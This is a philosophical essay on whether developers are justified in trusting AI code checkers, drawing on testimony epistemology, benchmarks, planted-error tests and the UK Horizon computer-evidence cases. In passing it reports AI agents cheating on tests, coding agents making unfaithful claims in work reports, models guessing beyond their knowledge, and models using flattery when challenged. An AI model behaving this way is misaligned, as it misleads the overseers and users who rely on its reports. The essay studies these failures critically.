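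Franklin seems right about this case. If a method can't find a pulse that somebody has just put into the bar, we have reason to doubt the method, whatever we believe about gravitational waves. The critics escaped the regress because they knew about the pulse without trusting a gravitational-wave detector. The developer likewise needs some facts about libraries that she can learn without trusting an AI checker.

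### Checking some items by hand

The developer could read fifty short functions herself, decide which ones misuse memory, and compare her results with A's. A local reductionist should approve of this check, since it is like visiting a friend to see whether he really has a new puppy. If she hires an expert to read the functions instead, her reasons rest on human testimony, and a strict reductionist will want her to have first-hand grounds for trusting the expert.

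But the functions she can check are mostly short. Many memory errors involve distant parts of a program, as when one file releases a piece of memory and another later tries to use it. A checker could be perfect on single functions and still be very poor at finding such errors. Elizabeth Fricker made a similar point about human speakers, who can be very reliable on one subject and much less so on another. Duede's argument that past performance alone can't justify relying on a deep learning model makes it even harder to justify trusting a checker on whole libraries because it did well on short functions.

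*Not Self-Decidable* (2026) tested a similar step by generating automatic checks for requirements in the EU's AI Act and comparing them with a reference judge. Checks that agreed with the judge more often on the first set of cases also agreed more often on new ones, with agreement rising from 29.6% in the lowest group to 76.7% in the highest. But agreement was a poor guide to whether an automatic check could really decide a requirement.

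Random sampling can help when the only obstacle to checking every item is that there are too many. If a company has 1,000 approved libraries, it could choose 30 at random and pay experts to study each one for as long as necessary. If they found no flaws, the company could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 10% of the approved libraries were flawed. Because the sample is random, the company doesn't have to assume that the other 970 resemble some easier set. This doesn't work for a library too complicated for any expert to judge, and experts may also miss flaws in the libraries they study.

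### When the answer key is wrong

Experts can be wrong even about problems they wrote themselves. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked physicists for unpublished research calculations with definite answers and gave 50 of them to AI agents. They converted the answers into numbers because having an AI judge compare each agent's formula with the expert's would have added another source of error.

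At first, GPT-6 Astra seemed to have got several problems wrong. When the researchers looked more closely and consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. After the experts corrected their solutions, Astra's answer was right in each of these cases, and its final score with web access was 49 out of 50.

If the experts had changed their answers because Astra is usually right, the test would have been circular. But an expert who reworks a calculation and finds a missing factor of two has her own reason for the new answer, because she used Astra's output only to decide where to look. However, some of the experts had used AI tools to help solve their problems, so the original answers were not purely human.

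Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found the same problem on a larger scale. Physicists reviewed 308 apparent errors by AI models on six physics tests and attributed 194 to faulty questions or reference answers, 95 to the grading, and only 19 to the models. In one case, the correct tension in a rope was √6*P*/18, where *P* is the weight of a ball. The model answered *P*/(3√6), an equal value, but the grading program gave it no credit.

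Correcting an answer key can also introduce a bias. On four of the six tests, the physicists reviewed only questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong. If the model had given the same wrong answer as the key, the review would have missed the error and the model would have kept its mark. The developer would introduce the same bias if she rechecked her labels only when A disagreed with them, so she should also recheck a random sample of the libraries on which A agreed with them.

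Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, in *Position*, argue that people and technologies construct every set of reference answers and that researchers should discuss the choices involved. Some answer keys are still less doubtful than others, since the two expressions for the rope's tension are equal whoever wrote the key. But if a key is wrong on 5% of the items, a perfect checker will appear to be wrong on those items. Once checkers make fewer mistakes than the people who label the items, the key has to be improved before a test can distinguish a very good checker from a perfect one.

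### Planting errors

If the developer removes the line that stops a function from reading past the end of a file, and confirms that nothing else prevents it, she knows the function is flawed without asking anyone. This is the programmer's equivalent of sending a pulse into Weber's bar. Physicists later secretly added fake signals to much larger detectors so that the scientists could practise, and Collins followed two of these "blind injections". A company could similarly slip flawed libraries into its checker's normal workload, without any sign that they are a test.

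Unlike checking by hand, planting an error lets the developer test the checker on a program of a million lines, which nobody could check completely. If the checker misses the error, she learns something about how it performs on very large programs.

But she has to assume that the checker responds to planted errors much as it does to real ones. One physicist raised this objection to the pulses that Weber's critics had used. As Feiten explains, an electrostatic pulse reaches one end of the bar, whereas a gravitational wave acts on all of it. The physicist tried to calibrate his own detector with a small rotating bar, which disturbs the detector through gravity.

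*RTLReviewBench* (2026) measured the difference for computer chips. Twelve AI models reviewed the same 42 designs, once with bugs that AI models had made while writing the code and once with a small planted change. They missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 planted ones, probably because a planted change, such as a reversed comparison, stands out, whereas a real bug is part of code that a model wrote to look right. The review systems in *Beyond Imitation* (2026) also all did worse on real mistakes in research papers than on planted contradictions.

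Franklin replies that when there is doubt about an artificial signal, physicists put considerable effort into showing that it is adequate. The developer can do something similar by comparing planted errors with a smaller number of real ones, as *RTLReviewBench* did. If the checker misses real errors three times as often as planted ones, she can adjust her estimate. However, the ratio may differ for other kinds of error, and she still needs some real errors that somebody has identified without relying on the checker.

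Good planted errors are also hard to make. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, researchers planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Their first attempts were too basic for the test to be useful in measuring the models, and they had to delete text as well as insert mistakes to make the errors subtle enough. They still couldn't count false alarms, because a model that objects to another part of a paper may have found a mistake that was already there.

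### Waiting to see what happens

Sometimes a physical result shows whether a report was right. In his book, Collins described scientists who struggled to build a new kind of laser. He admitted that in this case the circle was "readily broken", in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*. A working laser could vaporise concrete, and nobody disputed that it should.

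An AI checker's reports of faults can be as easy to settle. If it reports that an image with a width of zero will crash the library, the developer can make such an image and open it. Approvals are much harder to settle. A crash can show that an approval was wrong, but a year without one is little evidence that it was right, because nearly all the images that customers open are ordinary photographs. An attacker looks for the rare file that triggers a fault, and if he finds one, he has good reason to keep it secret. The provider may also replace the checker's model before enough failures are known to judge it.

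Even so, a long run of correct predictions might support trust in cases that nobody can check. The "no miracles" argument in philosophy of science is that the approximate truth of scientific theories best explains why their predictions succeed. Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024) argue in *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?* that a version of it applies to systems such as AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. If AlphaFold2 succeeds because it accurately represents how proteins behave, it should also do well on proteins whose shapes nobody has measured.

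The argument is weaker for an AI checker that outputs only "Approved" or "Rejected". Predicting the shape of a protein by luck is very hard, but a checker might build up a good record by approving tidy code with helpful comments, if careful programmers tend to write code like that. Its success would then not depend on understanding memory, and it would fail when an agent wrote tidy code with a serious fault. A checker that correctly predicts which file will crash a library, and at which line, provides much better evidence that it can detect the faults themselves.

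### A proof checker that people can read

A small proof checker gives the developer a different kind of reason, because she can read the program and see that its rules allow only valid steps. She therefore doesn't need to start with proofs that somebody else has labelled, though testing the checker on short proofs can still reveal bugs. A long proof consists of the same kinds of step as a short one, so success on proofs that people can check supports trust in proofs too long for them to check. For this reason, the method handles large problems better than any of the others.

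She still has to trust some other machines. A compiler has translated the proof checker into instructions for a processor, and the compiler or the processor could have a fault. Running a second proof checker on a different kind of computer reduces this risk. If she never reads the proof checker's code, she also has to take the word of people who have.

A proof checker can't settle a question that nobody has stated formally, such as whether a library is easy to maintain. But it can help the developer test an AI checker on formal questions. If the proof checker accepts a proof that a library makes no memory errors under certain conditions, she can give that library to the AI checker and count any memory error it reports under those conditions as a false alarm. She can then plant faults in the same library and count how many the AI checker misses. Neither count requires her to believe an AI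 checker. However, verified libraries may be simpler than hers.

### What each side has to accept

The four methods can give a reductionist good reasons to trust an accepted proof, and some reason to trust an AI checker on libraries and errors like those in her trials. They give her much less reason to believe an AI checker's approval of a large, unusual library that nobody has formally verified. Few people run even the simpler trials themselves, so a strict reductionist must say that many people who now believe AI checkers aren't justified in doing so. That conclusion isn't absurd, since people may trust AI checkers too much.

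The developer could instead loosen the condition and allow reasons that rest on testimony, as long as it doesn't come from the checker she is testing. She could then rely on a testing firm's published results without repeating its trials. This is much closer to how people learn about instruments. But if she has no independent reason to trust the firm, she believes it by default, which reductionists set out to avoid.

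An anti-reductionist can avoid the circle if the default right to believe testimony covers machines. The developer may then believe B's labels and use them to test A, unless she has reason to doubt them. But the anti-reductionist has to explain why this default is reasonable. The usual explanations for human testimony appeal to people's natural honesty or their fear of losing a good reputation, neither of which obviously applies to B. Burge's argument for relying on a computer requires that people understand the program's procedure.

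The default also needs a limit, or A could certify itself. The developer could give A a hundred libraries, believe every verdict, observe that A had been right each time, and conclude that it never makes mistakes. This would not test A, because A could not fail. Comparing A with B is better, since they might disagree, but if both models learned from much the same data, they may share the errors she is worried about. An anti-reductionist developer therefore also has reason to check some libraries by hand and plant errors in others. But she would be looking for defeaters, and would not have to finish before she was entitled to believe A's reports.

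## Is it gullible to believe AI checkers by default?

Elizabeth Fricker (1994, *Against Gullibility*) called a default right to believe testimony "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". A gullible person, in her sense, fails to screen out false testimony. Michaelian (2010, *In defence of gullibility*) notes that whether someone is gullible in this sense depends partly on her surroundings. Someone who believes everyone she meets will accept few falsehoods in an honest village but many in a market full of swindlers. So whether the developer is gullible to believe "I found no memory errors. Approved." on sight depends on whether anything makes such reports generally true. For human testimony, anti-reductionists have pointed to speakers' natural truthfulness, their rationality, and norms that punish liars.

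### Training in place of nature

Training could give an AI checker the tendency to report truthfully that Reid thought nature gives people. Developers can reward a model for reporting uncertainty and penalise it for inventing results. If the training works, the model's reports will tend to be true whether or not the user knows anything about the training.

But developers reward other things too. An interviewee in Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) lists speed, user satisfaction, helpfulness and task completion, and argues that optimising for anything besides truth will make AI less truthful. That seems too strong, since a company can reward speed and accuracy together. Rewarding user satisfaction is more worrying, because it may push a checker towards approving the work it checks.

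Honesty also makes human testimony more reliable than it could make a model's. An honest colleague who hasn't opened half the files knows it and says so. A model can overlook half the files and still output "I found no memory errors" without doing anything that resembles lying. *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* argues that if language models are bullshit machines, their outputs deserve no epistemic respect. Philosophers use "bullshit" for speech produced without regard for the truth. The description fits a model better if it has only learned to imitate reviews than if its developers scored its reviews against known faults.

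Reid could appeal to human nature because people are fairly alike. AI models differ much more, and in Gray Swan's tests the share of runs in which agents cheated ranged from under 1% to over 60%. A default right to believe AI systems in general would cover models at both extremes. An anti-reductionist could limit the right to models that are in fact truthful, and add that the developer needn't know whether hers is one of them, just as a child needn't know why her parents are honest. Two developers might then read "Approved" from different products, and only one would be entitled to believe it. If either looked up which product was more truthful, she would be gathering reasons, as reductionists say she should.

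### Fluent text and rational sources

Burge's argument starts from the idea that an intelligible statement is a sign of a rational source. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) denies that this holds for language models, arguing that they have no internal mechanism for forming, holding or revising beliefs. It calls it "epistemia" when plausible language takes the place of evaluating claims. If this is right, a developer who receives a well-written review by email can no longer infer from the quality of the writing that a rational being wrote it, even if a colleague did.

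The denial may be too sweeping. When a coding agent expects a test to pass, reads that it failed and changes its account of the bug, it does something that works like revising a belief, at least for the length of the task. But Burge also presumes that a rational source keeps to matters within its competence. Artificial Analysis found that several leading models guess about half the time when they don't know an answer. So even if such models are rational, there is little reason to presume that they stay within their competence.

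As Graham explains, the argument also requires the hearer's competence in taking in what others say to be reliable in normal conditions. The developer acquired this competence among people, so it may mislead her when she reads an AI checker's review, in somewhat the same way that a swimmer with perfect eyes sees underwater objects as closer than they are because she learned to judge distances in air. Perhaps a child who learns to talk partly from accurate AI systems will develop a competence suited to both people and AI, but that doesn't help the developer now. Burge's argument about computer proofs doesn't help her either, because it requires a procedure that the program's users understand.

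### Who pays for a wrong approval

Herbert (2025) argues in *Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge* that social norms push speakers so strongly towards the truth that people who accept what they hear will mostly form true beliefs. Nobody can shame an AI checker, but its vendor can lose customers or have to pay damages. Of the three grounds, this one applies best to AI checkers, because the pressure falls on people who can improve the product.

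The pressure is uneven, though. If the checker rejects a sound library, the developer may find out the same afternoon and complain, but if it passes a flawed one, she may find out next year or never, and by then she may have forgotten which tool approved it. A vendor that listens to its customers will hear far more about false alarms than missed faults, and the easiest way to stop the complaints is to make the checker more lenient. A human reviewer has a similar incentive to approve code too easily. But she knows when she has skipped a file and may feel ashamed before anyone finds out, whereas the vendor knows nothing about the individual review.

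Liability could correct some of this. A vendor that paid for every missed fault, however late it was found, would have good reason to plant faults in test libraries and count how many its checker missed. But vendors often disclaim responsibility for their checkers' output. Even a vendor that accepts responsibility is under pressure to be accurate on average, and may find it cheaper to pay for an occasional bad approval than to prevent it.

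### Do published error rates cancel the default?

Suppose that these grounds were strong enough to support a default right to believe AI checkers. A reductionist could still argue that hardly anybody can use it:

1. If a significant share of reports of some kind are false, nobody should believe a report merely because it is of that kind.
2. Published tests show that a significant share of AI checkers' approvals are wrong.
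3. So nobody who knows of these tests should believe an approval merely because an AI checker issued it.

What people know about AI errors would then cancel the right in practice, though it would still exist in theory. The first premise comes from Fricker, who used it against human speakers in 1994, pointing out that false statements are quite common, especially on some subjects.

This gives the anti-reductionist a reply. Everybody knows that people lie and make mistakes, but a traveller still seems entitled to believe the local who directs her to her hotel. Several of the physicists in *TheoPhysEval* made errors in their own reference solutions, and nobody concludes that a physicist's word is worthless. Suppose that a colleague misses 30% of memory errors and an AI checker misses 7%, but only the checker's figure has been published. It would be odd if a developer lost her right to believe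 the checker because of that figure, but could still believe the colleague because nobody had tested him.

The reply shows that known fallibility alone doesn't cancel trust, but the error rate matters a great deal. If 2% of approvals are wrong, that is mostly evidence that the next approval is right. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found an unfaithful claim in more than a third of coding agents' work reports. Somebody who knows this shouldn't believe everything in the next such report just because an agent wrote it. Fricker distinguishes strong evidence that a speaker is untrustworthy from a circumstance that merely cancels the right to presume that the speaker is trustworthy. The figure for coding agents only cancels that right. The developer should look at the log before she believes her agent's report, even though the figure doesn't show that the agent has made a false claim.

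Knowing the error rates also makes the default less important. Once the developer knows that 98% of approvals in cases like hers are correct, she has good reason to believe the next one without a default. If the figure is 62%, no default could make it reasonable for her to be sure. The default therefore matters mainly to people who don't know the figures. Herbert reads Burge as saying that only reasons available to a person can defeat her entitlement. On that reading, a developer who has never heard that AI systems make mistakes is entitled to believe the checker, while her better-informed colleague may not be. Eyesight gives the same odd result. A visitor who doesn't know that a gallery uses red lighting is entitled to believe that its white walls are pink, but the curator may not be. As news of AI errors spreads, fewer people are as uninformed as the visitor.

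Even at equal error rates, the developer has better grounds for trusting a colleague than an AI checker, because she can tell more about when he is likely to be wrong. The traveller knows that people tend to give bad directions when they are new to the area or in a hurry, or when the route is long. If she notices none of these, she can set aside her general knowledge that people make mistakes. Fricker advises hearers to work out why a speaker said what he did, and thinks this is a better guide than his past record. People can do this because they understand one another's motives and limitations. But an AI checker may find an obscure fault in one file and miss an obvious one in the next, so the developer can rarely tell that her general doubts don't apply to a particular case. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, reviews the strategies people use to judge familiar sources and likewise concludes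 that chatbots pose a new problem. A checker with a much lower error rate than the colleague could still deserve more trust overall.

Pritchard argues more generally, in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, that generative AI is an unsafe source of information, so trusting it is not a route to knowledge. Epistemologists usually call a belief safe if it could not easily have been false. By that standard, a belief based on one review is unsafe if a second run of the same checker might well have reached the opposite verdict. A belief based on eight agreeing reviews is somewhat safer, and one based on a formal proof that Lean accepted is much safer, even if a language model wrote the proof. Pritchard's criticism therefore seems right about taking a model's word for something, but it doesn't rule out gaining knowledge with a model's help.

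### Staying alert

Many philosophers on both sides think that a hearer must also watch for signs that a source is unreliable. Herbert retells Sanford Goldberg's example of Polyanna, who thinks the best of everyone. Polyanna believes something Erika tells her and has no reason to doubt it, but she would have believed it even if she had had excellent reasons for doubt. Goldberg concludes that her belief is unjustified, because a hearer must be someone who would respond to reasons for doubt if there were any.

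Goldberg and David Henderson think that an anti-reductionist can accept this condition. They compare it to memory, as Michaelian explains. When somebody seems to remember leaving her keys at work, her mind effortlessly checks whether this fits with her other beliefs, and she accepts the memory if nothing seems wrong. She can treat testimony in the same way. Fricker had already objected to this kind of compromise. She argued that a default right was supposed to excuse hearers from assessing the speaker, and a hearer who must always be alert is already assessing him. But Fricker allows that an attentive hearer may presume that a speaker is sincere unless she notices signs that he isn't. The two sides are now so close that it is hard to think of a conversation in which they would give a hearer different advice.

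Both sides assume that alert people notice the signs. Psychologists have tested this for lies, typically by having people watch recordings of volunteers telling equal numbers of truths and lies, and judge which are which. Graham, in *Deception detection research*, reports an analysis of 206 studies in which 24,483 judges were right about 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. Police officers did no better than students, and another analysis found that confident judges were no more accurate than hesitant ones. When researchers asked people in 75 countries how to tell that someone is lying, 63.7% said that liars look away. But honest people who fear that nobody will believe them often behave the way people expect liars to.

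Iizuka's simple model of filtering shows that such alertness achieves little. If 90% of what a hearer is told is honest and she sorts it correctly 54% of the time, about 91% of what she accepts will be honest. Believing everything would have given her 90%, and by filtering she rejects 46% of the honest statements. Michaelian concludes that watching for dishonesty is about as reliable as blind trust, and Joseph Shieber argues in *Against Credibility* (2012) that the evidence makes a requirement to monitor speakers untenable. Herbert adds that wherever monitoring produces mostly true beliefs, blind trust would too, because it is the speakers' honesty that makes those beliefs mostly true.

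Fricker has questioned whether we can learn much about real life from these experiments, since people there have more at stake than students following instructions. Graham answers that the research includes real police interrogations and lies between lovers, with much the same results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists empirical arguments for people's vigilance. Alertness can help even when people catch few lies on the spot, because if a few people discover a lie later and spread the word, lying becomes riskier for everyone. The same could happen with AI checkers, but only if users report missed faults and the vendor acts on the reports.

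### What people notice in an AI's answers

The developer has to notice when a review is mistaken, which is not quite the same skill as detecting lies. Fricker herself thought that honest mistakes are harder to spot than lies, and that a hearer usually has to know something about the speaker's abilities to judge his competence. A written review also has no face or tone of voice. It has a confident style, an explanation and perhaps some references, all of which a model can produce as easily for a wrong verdict as for a right one.

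Recent experiments suggest that these features often mislead people. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes one in which participants answered questions with accurate AI advice, faulty AI advice or no AI. Accurate advice improved their answers, but faulty advice made them less accurate than people who had no AI, so many can't have recognised it as faulty. Consulting the system also made people more confident, even when it led them to the wrong answer. If the same is true of code review, the developer's certainty after reading "Approved" is weak evidence that the approval is correct.

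References have a similar effect. Clark and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ding and colleagues, who found that adding citations to an AI's answers increased people's trust even when the citations were random. An AI checker that lists the files and line numbers it examined may seem more reliable for the same reason. The list helps a developer who opens the files, but it may only make her less careful if she doesn't.

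Challenging the system doesn't reliably expose its mistakes, either. Axios reports on a Harvard study in which professionals at the Boston Consulting Group tried to point out errors in a model's output. The more they objected, the more its replies used persuasive tactics such as flattery. So if a checker repeats its approval when the developer questions it, she hasn't gained much new evidence.

None of these experiments involved code review, and programmers may be better at spotting a bad review than most people are at spotting bad advice. A company could test this by giving its developers a mix of correct and incorrect approvals, some with explanations and some without, and recording which ones they accepted. Suppose they accepted 70% of the correct approvals and 50% of the incorrect ones without explanations, and 90% and 80% with them. The explanations would have increased their trust and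 made them worse at telling correct approvals from incorrect ones, and asking developers whether they found the explanations helpful would not reveal this.

The alertness condition must therefore require something different for AI checkers. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) adapts Edward Craig's idea of a good informant, who must be competent and must also show some detectable sign that others can use to judge whether to rely on him. For an AI checker, a useful sign is one that appears more often with correct verdicts than with incorrect ones. Agreement between repeated reviews meets this standard, at least for the proof grader that checked each item eight times, and so does a log showing that the tests ran. An alert developer would look for these signs and pay little attention to how sure the review sounds.

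### Lackey's conditions for a machine

Lackey's mixed view requires the source to be reliable and the hearer to have at least weak positive reasons for believing it. If a developer installs an unknown AI checker and believes its first approval, she has no more reason for her belief than the person with the aliens' notebook. She could improve her position in an hour by running the checker on a few functions she wrote herself, checking that its comments make sense, and planting a fault or two to see whether it finds them. This wouldn't satisfy a strict reductionist, but it may be enough on Lackey's view if the checker is reliable on libraries like hers.

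Lackey also requires suitable surroundings. In her example, Marvin asks Alfred which city he is in, and Alfred truthfully answers that it is Smithville. Anyone else in Smithville would have lied, so Lackey thinks Marvin was too lucky to have gained knowledge. The developer could be in Marvin's position if she picked her checker at random from an online store that sold mostly poor ones. Her small trial helps here too, because it would probably have led her to reject a bad checker.

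The developer's weak reasons may support less trust than the traveller's. The traveller can draw on a lifetime's experience of people to judge a local who answers without hesitating. A few sensible comments on short functions are weaker evidence of how a checker handles a library of a million lines. Lackey's view is therefore most plausible for code that resembles what the developer has already tried the checker on, and even there it may fail after an update she doesn't know about.

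In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) prefers a total evidence view, on which a reliable AI system's verdict is one reason to weigh alongside a person's own. The alternative is to let the verdict replace her reasons. Suppose the developer has noticed some careless handling of memory and puts the chance that the library is sound at only 20%. The checker passes it, and its record shows that it is 4.9 times as likely to pass a sound library as a flawed one. Her odds that the library is sound rise from 1:4 to about 1.2:1, or a 55% chance. If she had let the verdict replace her own reasons, she would have ignored the careless code and trusted the library far more.

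Lange also hopes that this approach will keep people's expertise from declining, and he admits that it is demanding. A developer who hasn't looked at the code has no reasons of her own to add, so the two views have much the same implications for her.

### Trusting the people who run the checks

A hospital patient usually believes her blood test result without knowing anything about the machine that produced it. She relies on the laboratory, whose staff regularly run samples with known values, investigate odd results and take the machine out of service when its readings drift. An anti-reductionist could defend a similar default for AI checkers. The developer would be entitled to believe "Approved" when it comes from an organisation that tests its checker properly, but this entitlement wouldn't extend to what the same model outputs outside that practice.

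This default has better grounds than one that covers the model alone. When an organisation says its checker is fit for use, people are making that claim, and they can feel ashamed or lose their jobs if it is false. This also meets Sparrow and Flenady's demand for a person who vouches for the machine. Hila (2025), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, develops a theory of how warrant is distributed across groups of people, which fits the laboratory well. The technician knows how to calibrate the machine and the doctor knows what the number means, while the patient may know neither. Marchal and colleagues also think trustworthy AI agents need supporting institutions and technical systems that record where information came from.

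The practice has to exist. A company may announce that an engineer oversees every review when he only clicks a button, or it may have a second AI model test the first and call the result an audit. In either case, the developer would have no better grounds for believing the checker by default than if she had used it on her own. A reductionist will therefore want her to find out how the organisation works before she trusts it. An anti-reductionist can say that she needn't, just as the patient needn't inspect the laboratory, if the practice is in fact good and she has no reason to suspect otherwise. That is more convincing for hospital laboratories, which have had many decades to develop their routines, than for companies that began selling AI reviews last year.

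Even a conscientious organisation can't test its checker on libraries that no expert can judge, so believing the checker by default is only weakly justified for those libraries, if at all. The justification can also lapse without any visible sign. If the vendor replaces the model on Friday evening and nobody tests the new one until Monday, the weekend's approvals will look just like the earlier ones, but no one will have checked whether the new model deserves the same trust.

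## How do courts treat the reports of machines?

Judges often have to decide whether to admit a machine's report when nobody in court can tell whether the machine was right, so the law needs a rule about who has to prove what. England and Wales have tried both policies that philosophers debate. Until 2000, anyone who relied on a computer's statement in a criminal case had to show that the computer was working properly, much as reductionists demand positive reasons for trusting a source. Since then, courts have presumed that the computer was working unless there is evidence to the contrary, which resembles a default right to believe.

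### Section 69

The old rule was section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) quotes its main conditions. The party relying on a computer's statement had to show that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking it inaccurate because of improper use of the computer. The party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly at all material times, or that any fault hadn't affected the document's accuracy. If the clock in a shop till ran an hour slow, for example, the shop could still use the till's record of what a customer had bought, though probably not its record of the time.

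In practice, the courts made section 69 fairly easy to satisfy. In the 1993 shoplifting case *R v Shephard*, a store detective testified that there had been no trouble with the tills. The House of Lords, then the highest court, accepted this evidence as sufficient. It held that the witness had to be familiar with how the system worked but didn't have to be a computer expert. A strict reductionist would want more, because a store detective would notice if the tills broke down but probably not if they made an occasional mistake in a long list of sales.

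The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended in 1997 that Parliament repeal section 69 without replacing it. The Commission thought that the section missed the main causes of error, since most computer errors are either immediately obvious or result from mistakes in data entry. Computers were also becoming too complicated for anyone to certify. Someone with a printout from another organisation's computer might be unable to show that the computer had worked properly. The section was also inconsistent, because it didn't apply when an expert witness relied on a printout to reach a conclusion but didn't put the printout before the court. Parliament repealed the section in 1999. According to Computer Weekly, the Post Office supported the change.

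### How the presumption worked in the Horizon cases

After the repeal of section 69, courts fell back on an older presumption that mechanical instruments, such as traffic lights and speedometers, are in working order. The Ministry of Justice sums up its effect on computers as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise. If someone shows that the software may not have been working correctly, the party relying on the evidence has to prove that it was. Evidence of a fault is a defeater, and proof that the computer was working defeats it. The prosecutor is asking the judge or jury to believe the computer, but the person who has to find the defeater is usually the accused, who already believes that the computer is wrong.

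Fujitsu supplied the Post Office with an accounting system called Horizon. Subpostmasters, who ran local branches, entered their transactions, and Horizon calculated how much money each branch should have. If a branch had less, the Post Office usually held the subpostmaster responsible, and it prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft or false accounting. Software faults had caused many of these shortfalls. Dillon's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal* puts the number of cases at over 900. Mayer Brown's *Technology in disputes* (2025) records that an Act of Parliament quashed the convictions on 24 May 2024.

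Seema Misra's case shows how hard it was to rebut the presumption. In 2010 a jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000 that Horizon showed as missing from her branch, and she went to prison. Her lawyers had asked repeatedly for data that might reveal faults in the system but didn't get everything they asked for. Fujitsu, Horizon's supplier, kept a log of known errors, an obvious place to look. When the Court of Appeal quashed her conviction and 38 others in 2021, it held that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly and to disclose what it should have. Misra needed evidence of a fault before the Post Office had to prove that Horizon worked, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence.

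It is less clear how much the presumption itself contributed to the convictions. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* observes that, as far as its author knows, nobody quoted the presumption in a subpostmaster's case. Lawyers may not have needed to quote something that everyone in court took for granted. Section 69 might not have prevented the convictions either. After *Shephard*, the Post Office could perhaps have satisfied it with a witness who said that Horizon was running normally. A Fujitsu engineer did give evidence for the prosecution at Misra's trial. A duty to prove reliability helps only if the court requires good proof and the other side can test it.

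The presumption is also a poor guide to cases like these even if computers rarely make mistakes. Suppose 10,000 branches submit monthly accounts for a year, which makes 120,000 accounts, and the software creates a false shortfall in one of every 10,000 accounts. There would be 12 false shortfalls and, if thefts are equally rare, 12 real ones. The software would be correct for 99.99% of the accounts, but half of the shortfalls it reported would be false, and prosecutors only bring cases about shortfalls. These figures are invented, but the problem arises whenever an organisation picks out a machine's rare alarming reports and acts on them.

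The subpostmasters' own denials were evidence against Horizon. If a hundred people who don't know one another all say money is missing from their accounts and they can't find out why, the software is an obvious possible cause. A jury that heard only one of them had much weaker evidence against the software, since guilty people also deny things. Only the Post Office and Fujitsu could see how many complaints there were.

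Sometimes the evidence may no longer exist. In Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Lord Beamish describes Capture, a system that some Post Office branches ran from floppy disks before Horizon. When he first raised the subject, the Post Office said it had no information about Capture, so he and other campaigners had to piece together the details themselves. In March 2026 the first Capture conviction was on its way to the Court of Appeal, but the woman convicted had already died and the Post Office was opposing the appeal.

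### Attempts to change the English rule

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to keep the presumption. It suggested limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of a fraud-detection program. The reform would not cover evidence that a device merely captures or records, such as text messages, digital photographs and breathalyser readouts.

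By this test, an AI checker's "I found no memory errors. Approved." is plainly generated, while a log of the commands that an agent ran is closer to a recording. The distinction is sensible here, since the log is much easier to verify. Breathalysers fit less well, because they calculate a figure from a sample of breath rather than recording one that already exists. The Ministry may have put them on the list because they are familiar devices with a narrow purpose, or because the courts handle so many driving offences. Either could be a good reason to treat breathalysers leniently, but neither concerns whether the device captures or generates its evidence.

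The call for evidence closed in April 2025. In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed in the House of Lords, the upper house of Parliament, to bring back section 69. According to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), she argued that the presumption had in effect reversed the burden of proof in some criminal cases. The minister, Baroness Levitt, accepted that it can be "an enormous obstacle for defendants". But courts see text messages, emails, medical records and printouts from the driver licensing agency every day, and she feared that having to prove that each computer worked could bring the criminal courts to a standstill. She saw a much better case for a rule limited to prosecutions that rest solely or mainly on a computer's evidence.

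Baroness Chakrabarti returned on 10 March with a narrower amendment, which Parallel Parliament prints in full. It would have abolished the presumption and let courts admit computer evidence in any of three situations: nobody challenged it, nobody could reasonably challenge it, or the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. This addresses most of the minister's worry, because hardly anyone disputes that a phone displayed a text message correctly. The second condition is more doubtful, because a judge in 2010 who had heard only that Horizon was a large, well-established system might have thought it unreasonable to challenge its evidence.

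Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the subpostmasters, used foreign examples to dispute the prediction that a stricter rule would bring the courts to a standstill. He told the Lords that, according to a letter from the minister, France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols before courts can rely on their output. India has a strict statutory procedure for authenticating digital evidence, and criminal courts in all three countries still function. These examples are good evidence that a stricter rule is workable, but they don't show how strictly judges there apply their rules, and *Shephard* showed that a strict rule can be lenient in practice.

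Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew her amendment after the minister offered to deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. The bill became law in April without the change. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026) records that the committee approved draft amendments on computer evidence for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate. The committee also discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked correctly.

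The draft seems to do much less than the withdrawn amendment would have done. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) describes the draft's purpose as encouraging compliance with existing conditions for admissibility. One of those conditions is in section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003. If a machine's statement depends on information that a person supplied, the party relying on the statement must prove that the information was accurate. If a clerk enters a payment of £200 and the software records it twice, section 129 requires proof that the payment was £200, but not that the software recorded it only once. Better compliance would therefore catch errors in what people enter, which worried the Law Commission in 1997, more often than software errors like those that sent subpostmasters to prison.

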